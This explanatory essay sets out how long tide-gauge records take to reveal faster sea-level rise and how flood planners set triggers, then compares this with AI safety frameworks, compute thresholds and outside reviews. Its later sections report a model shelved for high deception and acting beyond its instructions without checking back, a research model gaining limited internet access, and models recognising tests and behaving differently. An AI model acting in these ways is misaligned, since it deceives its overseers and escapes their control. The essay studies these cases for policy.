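A scatter of 30 mm is realistic for the Dutch coast, judging by how far the yearly values lie from the trend in the simplest model that Keizer and colleagues fitted. It gives these errors:

| Length of record | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.3 mm a year |
| 20 years | 1.2 mm a year |
| 30 years | 0.6 mm a year |
| 40 years | 0.4 mm a year |

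Doubling the length of the record reduces the error in the estimated rate to about a third of its previous size. A ten-year record is almost useless because that error is as large as the rate analysts want to measure.

Suppose the sea at some gauge has been rising at 1.4 mm a year and then starts rising at 3.6 mm a year, the averages that researchers found for two different periods at Southend. Analysts commonly accept a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. The difference here is 2.2 mm a year, so the standard error must be no more than 1.1 mm a year. It is 1.16 mm after 20 years and 1.08 mm after 21, so by this test analysts need 21 years of readings after the change.

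Twenty-one years is optimistic. Weather can make the rise look slower than it is, so analysts would have only about an even chance of detecting the faster rate by then. They would need 27 years for a chance of at least 80 per cent. The example also assumes that they know the old rate exactly and when the new one began.

The formula treats each year as independent, but a high year often follows another high year. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3, the standard error grows by about a third and the wait lengthens from 21 years to about 26. Reaching an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change then takes about 33 years.

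Analysts can shorten the wait by removing variation they can explain. When Keizer and colleagues accounted for the wind and the 18.6-year cycle, the remaining scatter fell by about 40 per cent. In the example, this would reduce the scatter from 30 to 18 mm and the basic wait from 21 to 15 years.

### The Dutch found it after about thirty years

The Netherlands has six main tide gauges with nearly complete records since 1890, so its scientists are well placed to detect a faster rise. In the first two official sea-level reports, they nevertheless concluded that a constant rate of rise since 1900 fit the data best. In the third, Stolte and colleagues instead found a rise of 1.8 mm a year until about 1990 and 2.9 mm a year since then.

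A university team had reached a similar result a year earlier. In *Evidence of regional sea-level rise acceleration for the North Sea*, Steffelbauer, Riva and colleagues (2022) analysed 100-year records from eight gauges and found that the rate of sea-level rise had changed at all of them in the early 1990s. The result was robust only if the records started before 1970 and ended after 2015. The team therefore needed more than 20 years of readings after the change to detect it reliably. The worked example needed a similar period, although it used a simpler method and a larger change.

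Keizer and colleagues averaged the readings from the six Dutch gauges and fitted a smooth curve instead of two straight lines, so they did not have to assume a sudden change in the rate. They concluded that the rise began to speed up in the 1960s.

| Analysis | Earlier rate | Recent rate | When the rise sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steffelbauer and colleagues | 1.7 mm a year | 2.7 mm a year | Early 1990s |
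| Stolte and colleagues | 1.8 mm a year | 2.9 mm a year | About 1990 |
| Keizer and colleagues | 1.5 mm a year (1940–1959) | 2.9 mm a year (2000–2019) | 1960s |

The three analyses use many of the same gauges, so their agreement on the recent rate doesn't independently confirm it. They also differ on when the rise sped up. The official monitor took about 33 years to report the acceleration if it began around 1990, and closer to 60 years if it began in the 1960s.

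Many earlier studies of the North Sea had found no significant acceleration. Keizer and colleagues explain that wind and the tidal cycle had masked it, and that researchers had not always allowed for the cycle. They compared the rate of sea-level rise in 2000–2019 with the rates in three earlier periods, and calculated how likely differences at least as large as those observed would be if the rate had never changed. The probabilities were 23, 5 and 6 per cent without any corrections, and all three fell below 1 per cent after correcting for wind and tide.

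The earlier researchers also had less data, since studies from 2013 and 2014 could not include the readings after 2015 that Steffelbauer's team found it needed. Some researchers had looked for the date when the rise would become significantly faster than anything observed so far, so they could find an acceleration only in the future.

Keizer and colleagues criticise Steffelbauer's assumption that the rate of rise could not be lower after the change than before it. That method could detect a faster rise but never a slower one, so its result is weaker evidence than it first appears. More importantly for planners, Keizer and colleagues' own estimate becomes less certain towards the end of the record, and they could not tell whether the acceleration had continued after 2000.

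This uncertainty has large consequences for long-term plans. If the rate of rise stayed at its 2000 level, sea level along the Dutch coast would rise 28 cm by 2100. If the rise kept accelerating as it did between 1975 and 2000, it would reach 50 cm. The higher figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Keizer and colleagues call it naive to assume that the acceleration will stay constant for the rest of the century.

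The Dutch government now accepts that sea-level rise is accelerating. *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the closing summary of the Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging research programme, opens by stating that this is happening both worldwide and on the Dutch coast.

### The lead time does more harm than the wait

A slow warning matters only if the sea rises a good deal before the works are ready. The next table uses the same formula, with a scatter of 30 mm and the two-standard-error rule, and assumes the works take 30 years after analysts detect the change. The extra rise is the amount beyond what planners would have expected at the old rate.

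| Change in rate | Years to detect | Extra rise by then | Extra rise when the works are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.9 mm a year | 33 | 4 cm | 7 cm |
| 1.4 to 3.6 mm a year | 21 | 5 cm | 11 cm |
| 3.6 to 13 mm a year | 8 | 8 cm | 36 cm |

A small increase in the rate of sea-level rise takes decades to confirm, but it adds only a few centimetres in that time, which a modest safety margin on a wall could cover. The last row uses roughly the average rate for the rest of this century in the highest scenario for the Thames. Analysts would notice a jump to that rate within eight years, but the sea would be 36 cm above the planned level when the new works opened. Even if they noticed it immediately, the difference would be 28 cm. In practice the rate would probably climb over several decades, which would make the early part of the increase harder to detect.

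For the most dangerous changes, then, shortening the lead time would help more than improving the gauge. Dutch planners have not yet established how long their lead times are. In 2025 consultants working for the ministry replaced their adaptation pathways with simpler timelines because there were too many possible pathways to keep track of. ENW's *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), the flood specialists' review of that work, found that the consultants had not clearly justified all the lead times. They had mentioned that the sea might rise faster but had not worked out alternative timelines for that case. ENW added that the time needed to prepare a change of strategy, including the public debate, may matter more than the time needed to carry it out.

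Some thresholds depend on the rate of rise itself. The consultants had written that the Wadden Sea, the shallow area behind the northern islands, could keep up with a rise of up to 20 to 30 mm a year. According to research cited by ENW, its tidal flats start to fall behind at about 4 mm a year. The Dutch rate is now about 2.9 mm. If the rate rose to 4 mm, analysts would again need 33 years to distinguish it from 2.9 mm with a scatter of 30 mm, and the flats would be falling behind throughout that time.

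### Counting floods instead of millimetres

A council might prefer to count floods because residents notice them more readily than a trend in sea level. The most damaging floods are too rare to count usefully, so Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, proposed counting smaller ones, which become frequent sooner as the sea rises.

They tested this with records from six New Zealand tide gauges. Each stage of their plan arrives in a ten-year period when the sea reaches a certain height five times. The heights differ in how rare they are today:

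| Stage | Chance of reaching the height in a year today | Median start of the ten-year period |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18% | 2030 |
| Trigger | 5% | 2043 |
| Threshold | 1% | 2054 |

The median dates cover all six gauges and three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. A flood height now expected about once a century would occur every other year, on average, in the decade after 2054.

Requiring five floods prevents most false alarms. If the sea did not rise, floods were independent and the council counted at most one a year, the signal would appear by chance in about 2 per cent of decades, and the trigger in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

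But the dates in the table mark the start of each period, and the fifth flood may not come until the end of the trigger period. If that period starts in 2043 and the fifth flood comes in its last year, the council finishes counting in 2052, two years before the threshold period begins. The Deep South Challenge's practice guidance says that even a full decade may be too short for a major change of plan, and suggests using a smaller, more frequent flood as the trigger.

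Using a smaller flood would give more warning but could lead a council to act decades early. Stephens and colleagues were 80 per cent confident that their signal would come before the threshold, but only 50 per cent confident that their trigger would. They concluded that it is hard to choose a trigger that comes in time without risking one that comes decades too soon, and they recommended adding social and economic indicators, such as whether residents can still get insurance.

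The method also needs different signals for different coasts. In Zanzibar, where tides matter much more than storms, the highest waters each year reach nearly the same level, so a small rise in the sea makes a rare height common. The signals chosen for New Zealand are already occurring in Zanzibar. At Cuxhaven in Germany, storms push the water far above an ordinary high tide, so the same signals would come much later. A council that copied another coast's flood count could be warned decades too early or too late.

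### Choosing what to watch

An authority can monitor more than its own tide gauge. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) sets out five criteria for choosing between indicators. An indicator should be measurable, timely enough for people to prepare a response, and reliable, with few false or missed alarms. It should also be convincing to the people who have to act and have institutional connectivity, meaning that it fits how the responsible organisations make decisions.

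Applied to three possible indicators of a faster rise, the criteria give mixed results:

| | Local sea level | Ice-sheet observations | New projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes, if the land's movement is known | Partly | Yes, but they are estimates |
| Timely | Too late for most barriers | Possibly early | Early |
| Reliable | Yes, after decades | Unknown | Uncertain, and may change |
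| Convincing | Yes | Less so, because the ice is far away | Open to dispute |
| Institutional connectivity | Strong for routine work | Weak | Strong where plans already use them |

Local sea level is hard to measure because the ground under a gauge can sink. Stolte and colleagues left out the gauge at Delfzijl, in the north-east, because rapid subsidence had made its data too unreliable. In *Bodemdalingsmonitor 2025 Geologische bodemdaling in het kustfundament*, Hijma (2025) lowered the estimate of natural subsidence at the six main gauges from 4.5 to 3.9 cm a century. The correction is 0.06 mm a year, much smaller than the uncertainty in the rate of sea-level rise.

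The official rate of sea level rise, which is based on the gauges, helps determine how much sand the Dutch government adds to the coast. At 4 million cubic metres per millimetre (see the previous section), an increase from 1.8 to 2.9 mm a year requires another 4.4 million cubic metres annually. Stolte and colleagues consider the 2.9 mm rate usable for about the next 15 years and their method unsuitable for anything later. That is long enough to plan sand additions, but planning a barrier requires looking much further ahead.

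Haasnoot and colleagues also recommended watching the global average sea level, which gives an earlier signal because it varies less than the sea level on one coast. They recommended tracking projections for 2050, 2100 and 2200 too, because the Dutch plan relies on assumptions about those years.

Ice-sheet observations might provide the earliest warning of a very large rise. After a workshop of 22 Dutch scientists and policymakers, Hermans, de Winter and colleagues proposed looking for changes that come before a collapse (*An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*). One candidate is how fast two West Antarctic glaciers, Thwaites and Pine Island, are losing ice. Another is the movement of fresh water in the South Atlantic, which in climate models changes before the Atlantic circulation collapses.

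Nobody yet knows how long after such a change the collapse would come, so planners cannot compare that delay with the lead time of a barrier. The warning may also have come already. Hermans and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the two glaciers will collapse even if greenhouse gas concentrations stop rising. If that is right, observing the ice would mainly help planners estimate how fast the sea will rise, which the same research suggests is easier to estimate than the date of the collapse. Other ice models still have to confirm this finding.

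An early warning also has to reach someone who can use it. Hermans and colleagues want the people who will use the warnings to help design the system, and they point out that the public will respond too. Companies might stop investing in low-lying areas, for example, which could reduce future damage, but a false alarm could hurt a town that was in no particular danger. The Dutch Signal Group warned about faster sea-level rise five years before the official gauge analysis confirmed any acceleration, although its warning concerned the period after 2050.

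### How much proof should a planner want?

An authority can get an earlier warning by accepting weaker evidence. In the Southend example, a rule of one standard error instead of two would cut the wait from 21 years to 14, but it would raise the chance of a false alarm in a single test from about 2 per cent to 16 per cent. If analysts repeated the test every year, they would have more chances of being misled by a few stormy winters.

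Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by strength instead of choosing one standard of proof. They would call a signal strong if there was less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing such a change without a real trend, moderate between 5 and 15 per cent, and weak up to about 25 per cent. On this scale, the uncorrected Dutch data gave a weak signal in one comparison and a moderate one in the other two, but a strong signal once Keizer's team had corrected for wind and tide.

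The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. The first section estimated that building a wall of 100 million ten years too early wastes about 26 million. Suppose that building it ten years too late adds a 1 per cent chance each year of a flood costing 1 billion. The expected loss from lateness is then 100 million. If p is the probability that the sea really is rising faster, building now is the better choice when:

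p × 100 million > (1 − p) × 26 million

This is true whenever p is above about 21 per cent. A town that insisted on 95 per cent certainty would be demanding far more than its costs justified. If spending 2 million on designs and land would avoid the same delay, the town should spend it at any probability above 2 per cent.

These costs are invented, and the result would change if the works harmed a port or forced people from their homes. Statistical tests also do not give p directly, because a 5 per cent chance of seeing the data without a real change does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the change is real. To estimate p, the town would have to combine its gauge readings with what scientists know about oceans and ice, and so rely partly on projections.

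### Acting on a projection

The main argument for using projections is that a gauge records only the rise that has already happened. If much of the expected rise will come from ice that has not yet melted, even a perfect gauge cannot show it in advance. The Environment Agency relied on a projection when it moved its upstream deadline on the Thames.

The objection is that projections change with each new model, which can move a deadline by many years. Suppose the sea has risen 15 cm at the town from the first section, whose wall can handle a 40 cm rise and takes 20 years to replace. If scientists project a rise of 8 mm a year, the town has 11 years before it must decide. If a new model projects 13 mm a year, the town should have decided a year ago. A third model might put the deadline 11 years away again.

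Waiting for the models to agree could take too long. Hermans and colleagues expect large uncertainties to remain for decades and warn that more research may reveal new ones. They found that officials often put off long-term decisions in the hope of better information, and that scientists and decision-makers expected it at different times. They advise against this delay. They also recommend more research into early warning, which several of them would probably carry out, but they would not obviously benefit from their advice to act sooner.

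When an official projection shows that the decision is due, the town could start designing the new wall, reserving land and consulting residents. It would commit to construction only if the next projection or its own gauge supported the first. Since preparation can take up much of the lead time, the town would lose few years by waiting for this confirmation, and it could stop fairly cheaply if the projection fell again. But it would need to agree beforehand whose projections to use and the date of the final decision.

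## What does this record suggest for AI policy based on indicators?

The flood authorities mostly had usable measurements, but often nobody had the money and power to act on them. AI policies built on indicators could fail in the same way. Their indicators are also less reliable, and the companies under scrutiny help to produce them, a problem that flood plans largely avoid. But an AI company can respond much faster than a flood authority, because it can withhold a model within days, whereas replacing a barrier takes decades.

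### Thresholds in company policies and in law

The AI policies most like flood plans are the safety frameworks that companies publish for their most advanced models. Each lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each ability would require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

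OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two main levels in its *Preparedness Framework*, High and Critical. It does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 but was still using these levels in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one for automated research. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Models that normally improve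 ninefold in a year would then have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9), because they would be making two years' progress in one.

The companies call these levels thresholds, but most work like the triggers in a flood plan, since reaching one is supposed to start a response. Unlike flood planners, who cannot delay a rising sea until a wall is finished, a company can often delay releasing a model until the safeguards are ready. Delaying release does not help if the danger comes from using the model inside the company, so both frameworks also cover internal risks.

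Lawmakers have chosen a simpler indicator, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer that crosses these thresholds must assess and report risks, among other duties, but may still release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles the risks that both laws cover.

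Training compute is easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a fixed limit goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose, as Anthropic does in an example, that better methods make each operation three times as productive every year. After two years, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far below California's limit, to match a model that once needed 10^26. Legislators therefore need to recalculate the limit, as the town in the first section needed to recalculate its trigger.

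### Plans that can change at any time

Some researchers have proposed adaptive governance for AI, but the closest proposals argue for the general principle without setting out pathways with thresholds and lead times. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing from climate policy and environmental management. It argues that policymakers must keep gathering evidence about AI because a system's behaviour may change abruptly and the effects may spread quickly to other systems.

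*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating each AI policy as provisional and deciding from the start how to revise it or roll it back. The order of policies also matters, because an early intervention can push development in a direction that is hard to correct with later rules. The Dutch draw pathways before investing in any measure for a similar reason. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) adds that governments need clearer responsibilities and rules that would still work if AI progressed faster or slower than expected through 2030.

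These are sensible principles, but existing AI policies apply them loosely. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards institute all describe their frameworks as "living documents". That phrase means the document may change, but it doesn't specify what observation would change it. An adaptive plan has to state that observation in advance, or its owner can revise the plan whenever it becomes inconvenient.

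### What OpenAI did when its tests gave bad results

OpenAI has acted on its indicators several times. In December 2025 it was already planning as though its new models could reach the High level (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). By August 2026 it thought a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI said it needed stronger safeguards.

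This looks much like a signal followed by a trigger and a response, all within less than a year. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided which safeguards were enough. On the Thames, by contrast, university researchers analysed the tide gauge data for the Environment Agency.

Later that month, the company gave up more by cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems linked the decision directly to these results, so the case passes the third test from the first section, that a reading led to a decision. It is unclear whether the company had set a pass mark before it saw the scores.

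OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August and more of its work from 20 September to 1 October. These pauses were more like New York's response to Sandy than a response to a planned trigger. The first came to light after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the second followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. But OpenAI acted far sooner after its incidents than New York did after Sandy.

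All these decisions were fairly cheap by a flood authority's standards. OpenAI released a successor to the cancelled model in November, so it lost weeks of sales from one product. A joint slowdown by several companies would cost much more, and nobody has tested a trigger for one.

### When companies moved the threshold

OpenAI has also relaxed its rules. In April 2025 it said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company was also adding more detail on how it would design safeguards and check that they worked. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says the August 2026 rewrite began as Astra approached the Critical level. There was a good reason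 for a rewrite, although the timing looks suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

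Critics saw this as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic employee, replies that the company always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

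Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with the changes marked, much as the Dutch do when they move their coastline reference. The Dutch moved the line at some beaches because nothing important was at risk there, but Anthropic changed what it promised to do about its most dangerous models. It then issued four more versions in less than five months, so outsiders have to check which version applied before they can compare its conduct with its promises.

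It can be hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold, as the one for automated research shows. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used figures in the report's private version to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

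*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate from the autumn as about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Because that range includes values both below and above two, the estimate cannot establish whether a threshold of exactly two has been crossed.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a revised share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, released the day before, had crossed the threshold, and it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic had therefore recognised the signal but had not yet said what it would do differently.

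### An outside body that has to report

The Dutch cabinet must send parliament a new Delta Programme every year, although the Signal Group can only advise. The closest AI counterpart is outside review, and companies have allowed more of it in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of four companies. In November, OpenAI began letting METR and three other organisations work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for handling disputes and publishing results.

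These reviewers have been willing to disagree in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But Anthropic decides what METR can see and can redact what METR publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

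Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic's November announcement concerned future models and the general pace of progress, so it is unclear whether the announcement made a review compulsory.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted, lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which is closer to what the flood record supports. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product, even if it decides well.

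AI indicators are harder to publish than flood indicators. Anyone can download tide gauge readings, and publishing them does not affect sea level. Anthropic says it redacted information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, and the public cannot tell how much each contributed to the redactions. A government body with full access and a duty to publish its conclusions would partly solve this, since it could do so while keeping the technical details secret.

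### A review every few months

The Thames plan has a monitoring review every five years, and the Dutch re-examine their strategies every six. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. So at least one AI company has fixed reviews, and they are much more frequent than those in flood planning.

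Reports every six months may still be too slow. METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would more than triple between two reports. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, which left enough time for another doubling.

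Scheduled reviews are therefore less suitable for AI than for coastal planning. Requiring a review before certain steps, such as a large training run or the first use of a model inside the company, would be better. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes this for one kind of training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing. Fixed dates would still be a useful backstop, since a company that believes nothing has changed could otherwise skip the review.

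Reviews can also uncover failures of routine monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that for 11 months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of that report, says the company then revised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Similarly, a Dutch annual check found that two storm barriers were less reliable than the law required.

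### An owner with money, and with something to lose

Work on Dutch beaches and dikes went ahead partly because a named authority had a budget for it. AI companies do well on this point. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about models together with the chief executive and must ensure the policy has enough resources. At OpenAI, a group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing, which the company can pay for without a finance ministry's approval.

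An AI company that owns its plan also profits from going ahead, whereas the Environment Agency does not earn more if it finds that a wall can wait. When OpenAI's managers consider a warning from their own safety group, they know what a delay would cost and what their competitors are about to release. A well-funded owner with a conflict of interest may act faster than a poorly funded one without such a conflict, but outsiders have more reason to check its decisions.

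No one is responsible for some of the most important responses. Anthropic's list for the whole industry includes security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but no company can make its rivals do this. The Environment Agency has a similar problem with riverside landowners, though it has legal powers over some of them. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough.

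### Counting backwards when the danger grows tenfold a year

Some responses to AI risks have almost no lead time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are operational triggers, like the rule for closing a storm barrier.

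Better security, new laws and defences against misuse take much longer, so governments and companies need to work backwards from the date they will need them. Because time horizons grow by multiplication, the calculation is a little different from the one for the sea wall:

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government needs a year to prepare new safeguards and wants them ready before AI can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month's work. On this measure, called the time horizon, the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. Time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

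| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during the lead time | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Trigger | 49 hours | 16 hours |
| Decision due | In 6 months | Nearly 3 months ago |

A government that used the older rate would think it had half a year left when it was already late. The same error arose in the example of the invented town's sea wall, but it is much larger here because the faster rate lowers the trigger by two-thirds.

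The companies' frameworks rarely include this step. Anthropic acknowledges that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research that would trigger milder versions of the safeguards. Such thresholds would work like the signals in a flood plan.

No trigger could come early enough for the slowest responses. The EU took more than four years from proposing its AI Act to applying the Act's duties to general-purpose models. At the current pace, time horizons would double about 14 times in that period. Legislators can avoid this delay by passing a law before it is needed and having its duties begin when a developer crosses a limit. The compute thresholds already work this way, which is a good reason to keep them despite their faults.

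### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

AI companies make more use of projections than most flood authorities do. The Environment Agency moved its upstream deadline because of a projection, but only at a scheduled review. Anthropic included expectations in the definition of its research threshold and then used them to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute limit, even if training hasn't finished.

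Anthropic has good reason to rely on expectations. Zinner explains that a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic also admitted in its November prospectus that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

The weakness is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. Dutch planners and their critics can argue about published sea-level scenarios, but METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. A company could also postpone a response by privately forecasting slow progress. It would be safer to let a forecast bring a decision forward but never delay it, and to publish enough of the forecast for others to check its accuracy later.

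Even honest experts find such forecasts hard. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but it comes from new, harder tasks, so it doesn't show which of her two judgements was better.

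### A tide gauge for AI?

The differences between the indicators are large:

| | Sea level | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Millimetres | Arithmetic operations | Scores, or hours of human work |
| Speed | A few millimetres a year | Set by the developer | Time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Who measures | Public bodies | The developer | The developer and some outsiders |
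| Can the developer affect it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How it goes wrong | Weather hides the trend | Better methods make it outdated | Models pass most of the tasks or recognise the test |

Sea level is easy to measure, but its rate of change takes decades to establish. For AI time horizons, the growth rate appears more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves depend on how long people take to do the tasks, and one plausible systematic error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace of growth, that would move the date a trigger is reached by a little over four months.

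Tests also become less precise once models can do most of the tasks. For this reason, METR's March estimate of a 12-hour time horizon had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range spans 13 months of progress. Adding new tasks solves this for a while but starts a new data series, as the Environment Agency did when it changed what it counted.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This makes a good result on a safety test less reliable evidence than a bad one, such as the result that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies should therefore require more evidence to relax a safeguard than to impose one.

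*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that AI capability has no proper scale. One more point on an AI test may mean a trivial improvement or a huge one, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. A test can therefore rank models without showing how much better one is than another. This matters for any rule based on the speed of progress. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, progress is steady when analysts count doublings but always accelerating when they count the hours gained. Whether a company has "doubled the rate of progress" thus depends partly on which scale it picks.

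Some thresholds avoid this problem because they describe an event, such as a model breaking into a well-protected system without human guidance. A model either can or cannot do this, even if testers disagree about borderline cases. Regulators would do better to base their most important triggers on events like this and use the trend in time horizons to estimate when they might happen.

### Is the comparison too weak to guide policy?

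A sceptic could argue that these differences make the flood record useless. Unlike the sea, AI developers can respond to a plan by adjusting their models, their tests and their rules. An AI company may also gain an advantage by releasing a model before its rivals, and coastal cities are not in a race of this kind. The flood record is also thin, since most of the strategic triggers have yet to fall due. A government that copied a slow, orderly planning method might also wrongly believe it was prepared.

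The case against copying the details of coastal plans into AI policy is strong. A five-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI, and monitoring for a decade before acting would be worse. The coastal record also cannot show how dangerous a model is or what level of compute should concern a regulator.

Many of the failures on the coast came from a lack of money or authority, as with the missing funding strategy for the Thames, and had little to do with the sea. AI policies also depend on organisations, which have less time to correct such mistakes. Features such as a legal duty and a standing budget seemed to keep flood triggers working. They are at least worth checking for in an AI policy, although a handful of flood cases cannot prove that they would work there.

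Recent cases of a company shelving a model or pausing a training run are good news, and they show that a company can carry out a quick decision that it controls. Like closing a storm barrier, that is weak evidence about harder decisions, such as building a new barrier. The AI equivalent of that harder decision is an agreement among rivals to stop at a certain level of capability until they can show that it is safe to continue.

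*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a proposal of this kind, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. But it has put off deciding where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass the check, as Hawke's Bay did with its triggers.
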